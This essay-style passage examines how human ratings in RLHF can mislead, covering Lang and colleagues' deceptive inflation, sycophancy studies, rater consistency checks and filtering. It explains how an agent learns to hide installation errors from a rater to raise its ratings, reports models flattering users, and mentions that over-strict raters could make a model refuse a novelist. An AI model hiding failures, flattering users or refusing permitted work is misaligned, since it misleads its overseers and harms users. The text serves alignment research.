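Some raters have good judgement and a clear question but see only part of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this situation mathematically. (Leon Lang, a computer scientist, is not the Lang whose test removes the benefits of an attitude.) In the paper's main example, an AI agent installs software on a user's computer, and the rater sees only a log of the agent's output, from which the agent can hide error messages.

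The rater has to guess what happened from what she sees. Write s for what happened, O(s) for what she sees, and G for the true value of an outcome. Her belief B gives a probability to each possibility s′. The apparent value of s is then her average over those possibilities:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

Lang and colleagues assume that the rater compares two logs by their apparent values, following Bradley and Terry's logistic formula. Ordinary RLHF treats her choices as comparisons of the logs' actual values, so it trains the agent to raise the apparent value.

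Some invented numbers show the effect. The agent has to install CUDA, a toolkit for graphics cards, and half its attempts fail. A successful installation is worth 6, and leaving the computer alone is worth 0. A failure that appears in the log is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −6, because the user doesn't know to fix it. Suppose hiding errors makes no difference when the installation succeeds. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried. Such a log therefore has an apparent value of 0.1 × (−6) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.6.

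| What the agent does | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| Skips CUDA | 0 | −0.6 |
| Installs it and shows any errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs it and hides any errors | 0 | 2.7 |

The best policy is to install CUDA and show any errors, but training favours hiding them. Raters would prevent this only if, when they saw an empty log, they thought a hidden failure was more than 83% likely.

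Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. A policy shows it if, compared with the truly best policy, it makes the rater overestimate results by more on average and also looks better to her. They define a second fault, *overjustification*, in which the agent corrects the rater's underestimate but does worse at the real task. Suppose the agent installs NumPy, a mathematics library. A successful installation normally leaves nothing in the log and is worth 6. The agent can also print a long log, but the rater dislikes reading it, so success is then worth only 5. If she sees no mention of NumPy and thinks there is only a 20% chance that the agent installed it, the silent success has an apparent value of 1.2. She therefore rates the installation with the long log much higher, even though she would rather not have the log.

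Ratings can favour length even when raters dislike it. A short answer from a careful model may look exactly like one from a careless model, so a rater who can't check the answers may sensibly choose a longer one that includes the reasoning.

In Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, one of the researchers, explains deceptive inflation and overjustification by recalling how his parents used to ask him to clean the house. Sweeping debris under the couch was deceptive inflation. Overjustification was going out of his way to carry the broom through the living room so that his parents, watching television, would see him working. Emmons stresses that the definition of deceptive inflation does not depend on what the agent knows or intends. An agent can learn by trial and error to hide messages because hiding them earned higher ratings.

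Lang and colleagues prove that any policy that looks best to the rater must show at least one of these two faults compared with the best policy. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees, and that no policy both looks best and is best. In four tests on deliberately simple examples with simulated raters, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a method given the rater's beliefs found it in three, once by luck. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so nobody can learn how much the rater would mind the suppression from choices between logs, however many there are.

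The philosophical tests give little ground for objecting to the rater's choice. The lack of errors in the log is relevant to whether the installation worked, and that is the right question for her to answer. She would have the same reason if her approval had no consequences. Her mistake is to misjudge how much an empty log proves. The developer could correct it by running a test program on the machine and showing her the result, without asking about her motives.

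### Agreement with the user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to flatter users, or to agree with them when it shouldn't. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) found it in five AI assistants and traced part of it to human ratings. In preference data from Anthropic, raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. People and reward models also sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

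The problem became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Trials with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, its account doesn't show how much of the flattery the new reward caused.

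Experiments can isolate the effect of agreement better. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two, and the version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds a third. In one experiment, 804 people imagined that they were in a quarrel described on Reddit. Reddit users had judged that the writer was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. Each participant read a reply that either took the writer's side, as GPT-4o had, or agreed with the Reddit users in a similar style. Participants who read the affirming reply rated its quality about 0.64 points higher on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.97).

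In the live version, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers instructed the bot to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. People rated the affirming bot's quality 0.46 points higher (0.27 to 0.66) and trusted it more. This result is harder to interpret because nobody had established who was in the wrong. A participant who had behaved well had good reason to give a bot that condemned her a lower rating. The experiments also had no neutral reply, so they don't show whether people were rewarding agreement or punishing criticism.

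Warmth mattered much less than agreement. In the first experiment, the researchers also varied whether the reply sounded like a close friend or a machine, and found no significant effect on its rated quality. The label saying who wrote the reply mattered more. In the experiment they added for *Science*, people rated identical text 0.64 points higher when they thought a human had written it.

Cheng and colleagues found that participants often called the affirming AI objective, fair or honest, and that people who talked to the disapproving AI used such words about equally often. If participants were only reporting their enjoyment, we might expect them to describe the affirming AI as kind or supportive instead. Their choice of words suggests that at least some of them believed they were judging the quality of the advice. If so, they were making a mistake rather than answering a different question,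 and a clearer question on the form wouldn't help them much.

The participants judged replies about their own supposed or real behaviour, whereas most preference data covers all sorts of requests. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) studied three public data sets in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. A language model scored from 0 to 6 how far each response agreed with a claim by the user, and assessed whether the claim was valid. The researchers then subtracted the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was the less agreeable one from the share in which it was the more agreeable one.

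| Type of claim | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested claims about morals or relationships | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Excluding ties, people preferred the more agreeable response in about 59% of comparisons in Anthropic's data and in Chatbot Arena, and in about 52% in Community Alignment. Many of these choices were sensible because the user was right. But the 23.4% figure for Chatbot Arena is worrying, because people there favoured agreement most strongly on claims that deserved correction.

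Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that people did different tasks in the different data sets. Anthropic's crowdworkers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena's voters were real users, and Community Alignment's raters came from five countries and took part in a project on diverse values. The differences in the table could therefore come from the task, the people or the conversations. They also depend on a language model's scores. On a sample of 299 responses, its scores for inappropriate agreement matched the judgment of most human judges 92% of the time.

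If users are usually right, raters will usually be right to prefer agreement, and a reward model may learn from these sensible ratings that agreement is good in general. Suppose the user's claim is true in 90 of 100 pairs and the raters choose correctly in all 100. A reward model that scores responses only on agreement will predict 90 of the choices. To train it to favor agreement only when the user is right, the developer needs more examples in which the user is wrong. Removing bad ratings won't help, because all the ratings are correct.

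A developer can also build flattery into the question a judge is asked. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A judge who follows them has a constitutive reason to favour agreement with a false claim. Hieronymi's account helps us identify which reasons bear on a question, but not whether it is a good question to ask.

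The researchers then trained a small model on an automated judge's scores, using 20 values they had picked as likely to reward sycophancy. The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases on average when the instructions emphasised the value, and in 36.9% when they emphasised its opposite. For 20 values picked at random, the difference was positive for some and negative for others.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, question whether ratings cause most sycophancy. They tested three small open models on three measures of sycophancy after each stage of training. Before preference training, developers usually train a model to imitate example answers. After this stage, the models were already about as sycophantic, on average, as their final versions. Preference training then raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage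 points.

This is good evidence that cleaning up ratings alone wouldn't stop models from flattering people. It is weaker evidence about human raters, because most of the preference labels for at least one of the models, Tülu 3, came from another language model. Yang and colleagues also measured how sycophantic each model was, and a model can learn from flattered raters without becoming more sycophantic overall if other preference data offsets the effect.

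### The comforting answer and the flattering one

The bereaved rater and the story writer both got their pleasure from reading response A, not from approving of it, but they had asked for different things. The bereaved rater wanted comfort and A gave it to her, whereas the writer wanted criticism, so her enjoyment is evidence only that A was enjoyable.

Still, whether comfort or pleasure in praise is a good reason can depend on the situation. Suppose the writer is going to read her story to an audience in ten minutes and asks for encouragement. She has no time to fix the ending, so a response that truthfully tells her what is good about the story may be what she needs. Now suppose the dog's owner asks whether the dog would have lived if she had gone to the vet a day earlier. Telling her that nothing could have been done will console her, but if that is false and she has another dog, she may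 wait too long again and lose that dog too.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues make a similar distinction. They count agreement as sycophantic only when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance, and they accept that acknowledging what someone has been through can be appropriate. A grieving person who says she misses her dog doesn't need correcting, but a writer who thinks her story's ending works may be wrong. Someone has to read the story and judge the ending to find out, and that judgment is a large part of what the developer wanted from the rater.

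Lambert leaves open whether the person who writes a request should also rate the responses, and the answer seems to differ between the two cases. A stranger rating the criticism of the story gets little pleasure from the praise, because it isn't about her, and she can still see that the ending makes no sense. But a stranger who hasn't lost a dog can only guess whether the message of comfort would console someone who has. So it would make sense to ask strangers to rate criticism and users to rate comfort. Telling strangers to choose as if they had written the request, as in Anthropic's data, could lose some of the advantage of having them rate criticism, because they may pick what they think the writer would enjoy.

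Users aren't always good judges of their own interests, either. The writer might rate the flattering response lower a month later, after three magazines have rejected her story because of its ending. The bereaved user would probably still be glad of the comfort. A developer could ask both again after a few weeks, but by then other things will have influenced their answers, and many users won't reply.

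Other people's interests can matter too. In the experiments on quarrels, people who received affirmation were more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Their willingness was 28% and 21% lower in the two experiments with imagined quarrels, and 10% lower in the live chats. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the quarrel. Cheng and colleagues found an apology or an admission of fault in 75% of the messages written after a disapproving reply, and in 50% of those written after an affirming one.

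Suppose a user has let a friend down and asks the model to reassure her. A reassuring response does what she asked, makes her feel better, and may still please her a month later. The developer may have no objection to it if only her interests count, but it may be the worse response if the friend's interests count too, because he is less likely to get an apology. He never sees or rates the response, so his interests affect the data only if raters consider them, either unprompted or because the developer tells them to.

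## Inconsistent ratings and the effects of filtering them out

Even if a developer can't find out why a rater picked response A, they can check whether she would pick it again. They can show her the same pair a week later, swap the order of the responses or reword the question, and distrust any choice that changes. This sorts ratings by how stable they are, regardless of the rater's reasons.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue for checks of this kind in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*. They think developers have worked for years on how to combine people's preferences but have done almost no work on whether the ratings record preferences.

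### Four types of response

Ghafouri and colleagues divide ratings into four types. A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion. People often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. In 1964 Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same policy question months apart gave almost random answers.

A *constructed preference* is one that a rater forms on the spot from whatever she happens to notice. For example, people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate.

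A *measurement artifact* comes from a fault in the rating process, such as a rater misunderstanding the task. A *genuine preference* is mostly stable over time and across different wordings, fits the rater's other attitudes, and predicts her behavior. Ghafouri and colleagues advise developers to drop or down-weight non-attitudes, ask about constructed preferences more carefully, fix the causes of measurement artifacts, and train on genuine preferences.

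They propose four checks. Does the rater give the same answer when she sees the same item later? Does she give it when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, or when the order changes? And does she take similar positions on different items that involve the same value? For a choice between two responses, her score on the first check is

temporal consistency = repeated items she answers the same way / all repeated items

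Someone who clicks at random scores about 0.5. Ghafouri and colleagues treat two scores on a 100-point scale as the same if they are within 15 points of each other.

For routine use, they suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per rater. This sample is small enough that someone who clicks at random has about a 6% chance of matching her own earlier ratings on at least 14 of 20 repeats.

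### Repeated scores in PRISM

PRISM is a public data set in which people scored AI models' responses in conversation. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of nearly identical material that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. They found 136 such pairs out of 683, or 19.9%. An appendix that uses a much larger pool of pairs reports 54.9%. But the two responses were identical in only 65 of the 136 pairs, and a rater may have good reason to score different responses differently. The strictest comparison leaves 44 cases, in which one person gave different scores to the same response from the same model to the same prompt.

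One rater said "Hello", and the model answered "Hi there! How can I help you today?" She scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. All 44 had failed the same check, so the researchers couldn't have used it to tell the types apart. Instead, they read the material and judged, among other things, whether the response was good and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about it. The circularity problem therefore returns, because someone has to judge the responses to classify the ratings.

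This also makes one of their results less impressive. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar formulas were classified as non-attitudes, but the researchers had already decided that nobody could plausibly have a stable preference about a greeting. They acknowledge that the classification required interpretation and that other researchers might disagree about borderline cases.

### Rewording a harmful request

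In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. The participants saw no responses to the requests. Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of similar requests. They judged that three pairs differed only in wording, and the two ratings in these pairs were more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring the alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate its boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

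That zero seems hard to justify. But in another pair, the wording arguably matters. One request asks how a security researcher would find weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", and the other asks for detailed steps and comes from someone who says they are studying. A careful rater could think the second is riskier. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves treat a stated wish to avoid harm as a reason for a lower score in a different pair. A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and the whole analysis is based on seven pairs.

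### Removing the less consistent half

To study filtering, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure. Language models grouped the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater and theme, the researchers then calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of her ratings within the theme / average variance of equally many of her ratings chosen at random

A ratio well below 1 means she rates requests on the same theme more alike than we would expect from her other ratings. They think a ratio near 1 suggests weak or absent preferences.

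This measure compares a rater's scores for different requests on the same topic, not repeated scores for the same request. Suppose a rater sees five requests about privacy, ranging from innocent to appalling, and scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, which gives a variance of 800. If five of her ratings chosen at random have the same variance on average, her ratio is 1, even though she may have judged every request correctly. Another rater who gives all five an 80 just because they mention privacy has a ratio of 0, as long as her other ratings vary. The measure may therefore penalise raters for noticing differences between requests.

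The more consistent half of raters, those with lower ratios, gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average than the other half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half that, or 6.6 points, because the overall average lies about midway between the averages of the two halves.

Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated small panels of raters. For each request, they repeatedly drew five people and took the majority's verdict on whether it was harmful, with 50 as the dividing line. They report that filtering reversed this verdict for 18.6% of requests. Their appendix counts 17 reversals when the panels came only from the more consistent half of raters, and 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. Out of 150 requests, 17 is 11.3% and the total of 28 is 18.7%, so the reported 18.6% may combine the two counts. Li and colleagues had chosen mainly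 borderline requests, aiming to take 64% of them from the middle three of eleven levels of harm, so a small change in the average rating can reverse many verdicts.

We can't tell which of these verdicts were correct, because the data include no independent judgement of how harmful each request was. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the less consistent raters as more permissive, but we could equally describe the others as too strict. A rater who scores every question about poison as highly harmful will be very consistent, but a model trained on her ratings may refuse to help a novelist who asks how a poison works. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering improves reward models.

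### Steady raters and thoughtful ones

Checking for stability has some advantages over the philosophical tests. It applies directly to clicks and needs only another click from the rater. It also doesn't presuppose which responses are good, unless someone then classifies the results by hand.

But the check gets only two of the four agreed cases right. The rater who knows how altitude affects boiling picks the accurate answer every time, so she passes. The tired rater picks whichever response comes first, so reversing the order reverses her choice, though she would look consistent if the developer repeated the pair in the same order. Her tiredness causes the click but isn't a reason for it, and the check detects this without a theory of reasons. But the rater who wants the bonus picks the longer response in either order, and the soft-hearted rater gives in to the plea each time she reads it,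 so both wrongly pass.

A rater who always rewards flattery can also pass all four checks. Ghafouri and colleagues would then say that she has a genuine preference for flattering responses, which may well be true, but her preference doesn't make those responses better.

A thoughtful rater may fail a consistency check. Suppose A is more accurate, B is easier to follow, and she thinks accuracy and clarity matter about equally. On Monday she notices a mistake in B and picks A. On Thursday she imagines a confused reader and picks B. She has a right-kind reason both times. Ghafouri and colleagues call consistency necessary for a valid rating, but the only genuine preference they identified in PRISM was inconsistent. A person scored the same political answer 63 and then 85, and the researchers thought her views were real but unsettled.

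Removing raters who waver also distorts the rewards. Suppose each rater has a 70% chance of picking A whenever she sees a certain pair. The developer shows everyone the pair twice and keeps only the raters who choose the same response both times. The chance of picking A twice is 0.7² = 0.49, and the chance of picking B twice is 0.3² = 0.09. A's share among the remaining raters is therefore 0.49 / 0.58, or about 84%, and the reward difference is

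ln(0.49 / 0.09) ≈ 1.69

This is twice the original difference of 0.85, although nobody has become any more convinced that A is better. The filter has thrown away the evidence that the choice was close. (If 70 raters always pick A and 30 always pick B, the filter changes nothing.)

Raters can also be consistent while answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. If the form asks which response is more helpful to the person whose dog has died, the rater who reads "helpful" as informative will always pick the explanation of the disease, and the one who reads it as supportive will always pick the consolation. Repeating the question won't reveal this difference. A developer who mistakes it for a difference in values might train a separate reward model for each rater, when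 a clearer question would have been enough. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend looking for such misunderstandings by interviewing raters about how they read the question and testing statistically whether particular items work differently for different groups.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of pairs of responses on a five-point scale. When they rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. But they agreed much less with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does, was only 0.37 for overall similarity. It was 0.61 for similarity of form, which is presumably easier for different people to judge in the same way.

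A person's inconsistent labels can still follow a pattern. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) compared how one expert reader and three families of language models divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled what each segment did in the story. Months later, the expert divided the myths in much the same places but gave the segments different labels. She went through much the same sequence of labels, but started it one step earlier or later. Shvets suggests that labels presented as human may come from a model if they are as stable as the divisions. A single reader of Sumerian myths can't establish this in general, but if it holds for ratings, a strict consistency filter would favour raters who secretly paste the task into a chatbot.

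### Raters under strain

A rater's judgement may also drift over weeks of distressing work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit for this. Their paper sets out a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but it reports no data, and its figures for the size of the effect are illustrative. The evidence of strain comes mainly from people who moderate content or label it for safety. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say direct evidence about preference raters is limited.

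They hypothesise that strained raters come to favour responses that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate the person unconditionally and delay practical advice. If a fraction f of ratings come from strained raters, and strain raises their chance of picking such a response by δ, the response's overall share rises by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53% to 47%, and the reward difference rises from 0 to about 0.12. Hiring more raters under the same conditions wouldn't remove this shift, because it always goes in the same direction.

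Raters who share managers, schedules and upsetting material may also make similar errors. In one of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. Their ratings are about as informative as those of 48 independent raters.

Outsiders can rarely see raters' working conditions, so the audit examines models instead. Auditors would give each model 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. They would measure, for example, how early a response validates the user and the ratio of validation to redirection. If the hypothesis is right, validation should be strongest for prompts about distress and close to normal for neutral ones.

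The pilot would compare three versions of Tülu 3, a model whose preference ratings came from GPT-4o. A positive result would therefore show that the measurements work, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say it couldn't show that any rater's state caused the pattern.

Their most direct prediction is that raters will favour validating responses more as their exposure to distressing content increases. Only a company with records of its raters' work can test this. It could have raters judge the same pairs of responses before and after a period of distressing work, and compare the changes in their ratings with those of raters who had done other work. This test could miss a rater who was distressed the whole time, because her answers might not change.

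### What a filter keeps and discards

Suppose a developer has 1,000 ratings, and 200 of them are contaminated, meaning that they don't reflect the rater's judgement of the responses. A consistency test flags 70% of the contaminated ratings, but also 10% of the sound ones.

| | Contaminated | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 140 | 80 | 220 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 720 | 780 |

If the developer drops every rating the test flags, contamination falls from 20% to about 7.7% (60 of the 780 remaining ratings). However, 80 of the 220 discarded ratings, or about 36%, were sound.

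Suppose instead that the 200 bad ratings come from people who consistently reward flattery. The test may flag none of these ratings while still removing 80 good ones, which would raise contamination to 200/920, or about 21.7%. Filtering reduces contamination only if the test flags a larger share of the bad ratings than of the good ones.

Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest giving less weight to doubtful ratings. If each flagged rating in the first example counts half as much as the others, the contaminated ratings have a total weight of 60 + 70 = 130 out of 890, or about 14.6%. This loses less sound data than dropping the flagged ratings, but keeps more of the contamination.

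The developer could also repeat the 220 flagged comparisons. Suppose the raters confirm 60 of the 80 sound ratings and 30 of the 140 contaminated ones. If she keeps the confirmed ratings along with the unflagged ones, she has 870 ratings, of which 90, or about 10.3%, are contaminated, and she has lost only 20 sound ones. This requires 220 more ratings, and is worth doing mainly if something has changed, for instance if the rater has rested, the responses appear in the opposite order or the question is narrower. The developer also shouldn't show the rater her earlier choice, since people will often defend a choice they never made. Asking again won't give a rater a preference if she had none in the first place.

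### Losing minority judgements

The sound ratings that a filter removes may come disproportionately from one group. Suppose 100 of the 800 sound ratings come from people who have suffered abuse online, and the test flags 45 of those ratings and 35 of the other 700. It still flags 10% of the sound ratings overall, but the group's share of the remaining sound ratings falls from 12.5% to 55/720, or about 7.6%. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher harm ratings, so removing many of their ratings could change what a model learns about harm.

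Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three common filters on two data sets in which earlier researchers had identified the spammers. One contained safety ratings from 123 people, and the other 207 crowdworkers' answers to a survey about their work. The filters score people mainly by comparing their labels with other people's, rather than by checking whether they give the same answer when asked again. They often removed people who disagreed with the majority instead of spammers. On the safety ratings, the filters did best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2% to 4% of people. On the survey, none of them ever classified people more accurately than removing nobody would have. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of raters.

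They also found that most spammers looked much like everyone else, and the recognisable ones tended to repeat one answer instead of clicking at random. Someone who answers "No" to every question will give the same answers next week, so asking her again wouldn't catch her either.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, describes filtering after collection as another point where marginalised people can disappear from the data. But keeping all the spam doesn't protect them, because in *NUTMEG*'s (2025) simulations, estimates of a minority's opinion became less accurate as spam increased. Smaller groups also needed more ratings per item. If a group makes up 10% of raters and three people rate each item, about 73% of items will have no rating from the group. With fifteen people per item, about 21% will have none.

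Fleisig and colleagues suggest using other evidence to identify spammers, such as how long raters spend on each item and whether they can answer questions with known answers. A developer could combine these with consistency checks, and look at whose ratings the filter flagged before deleting any.
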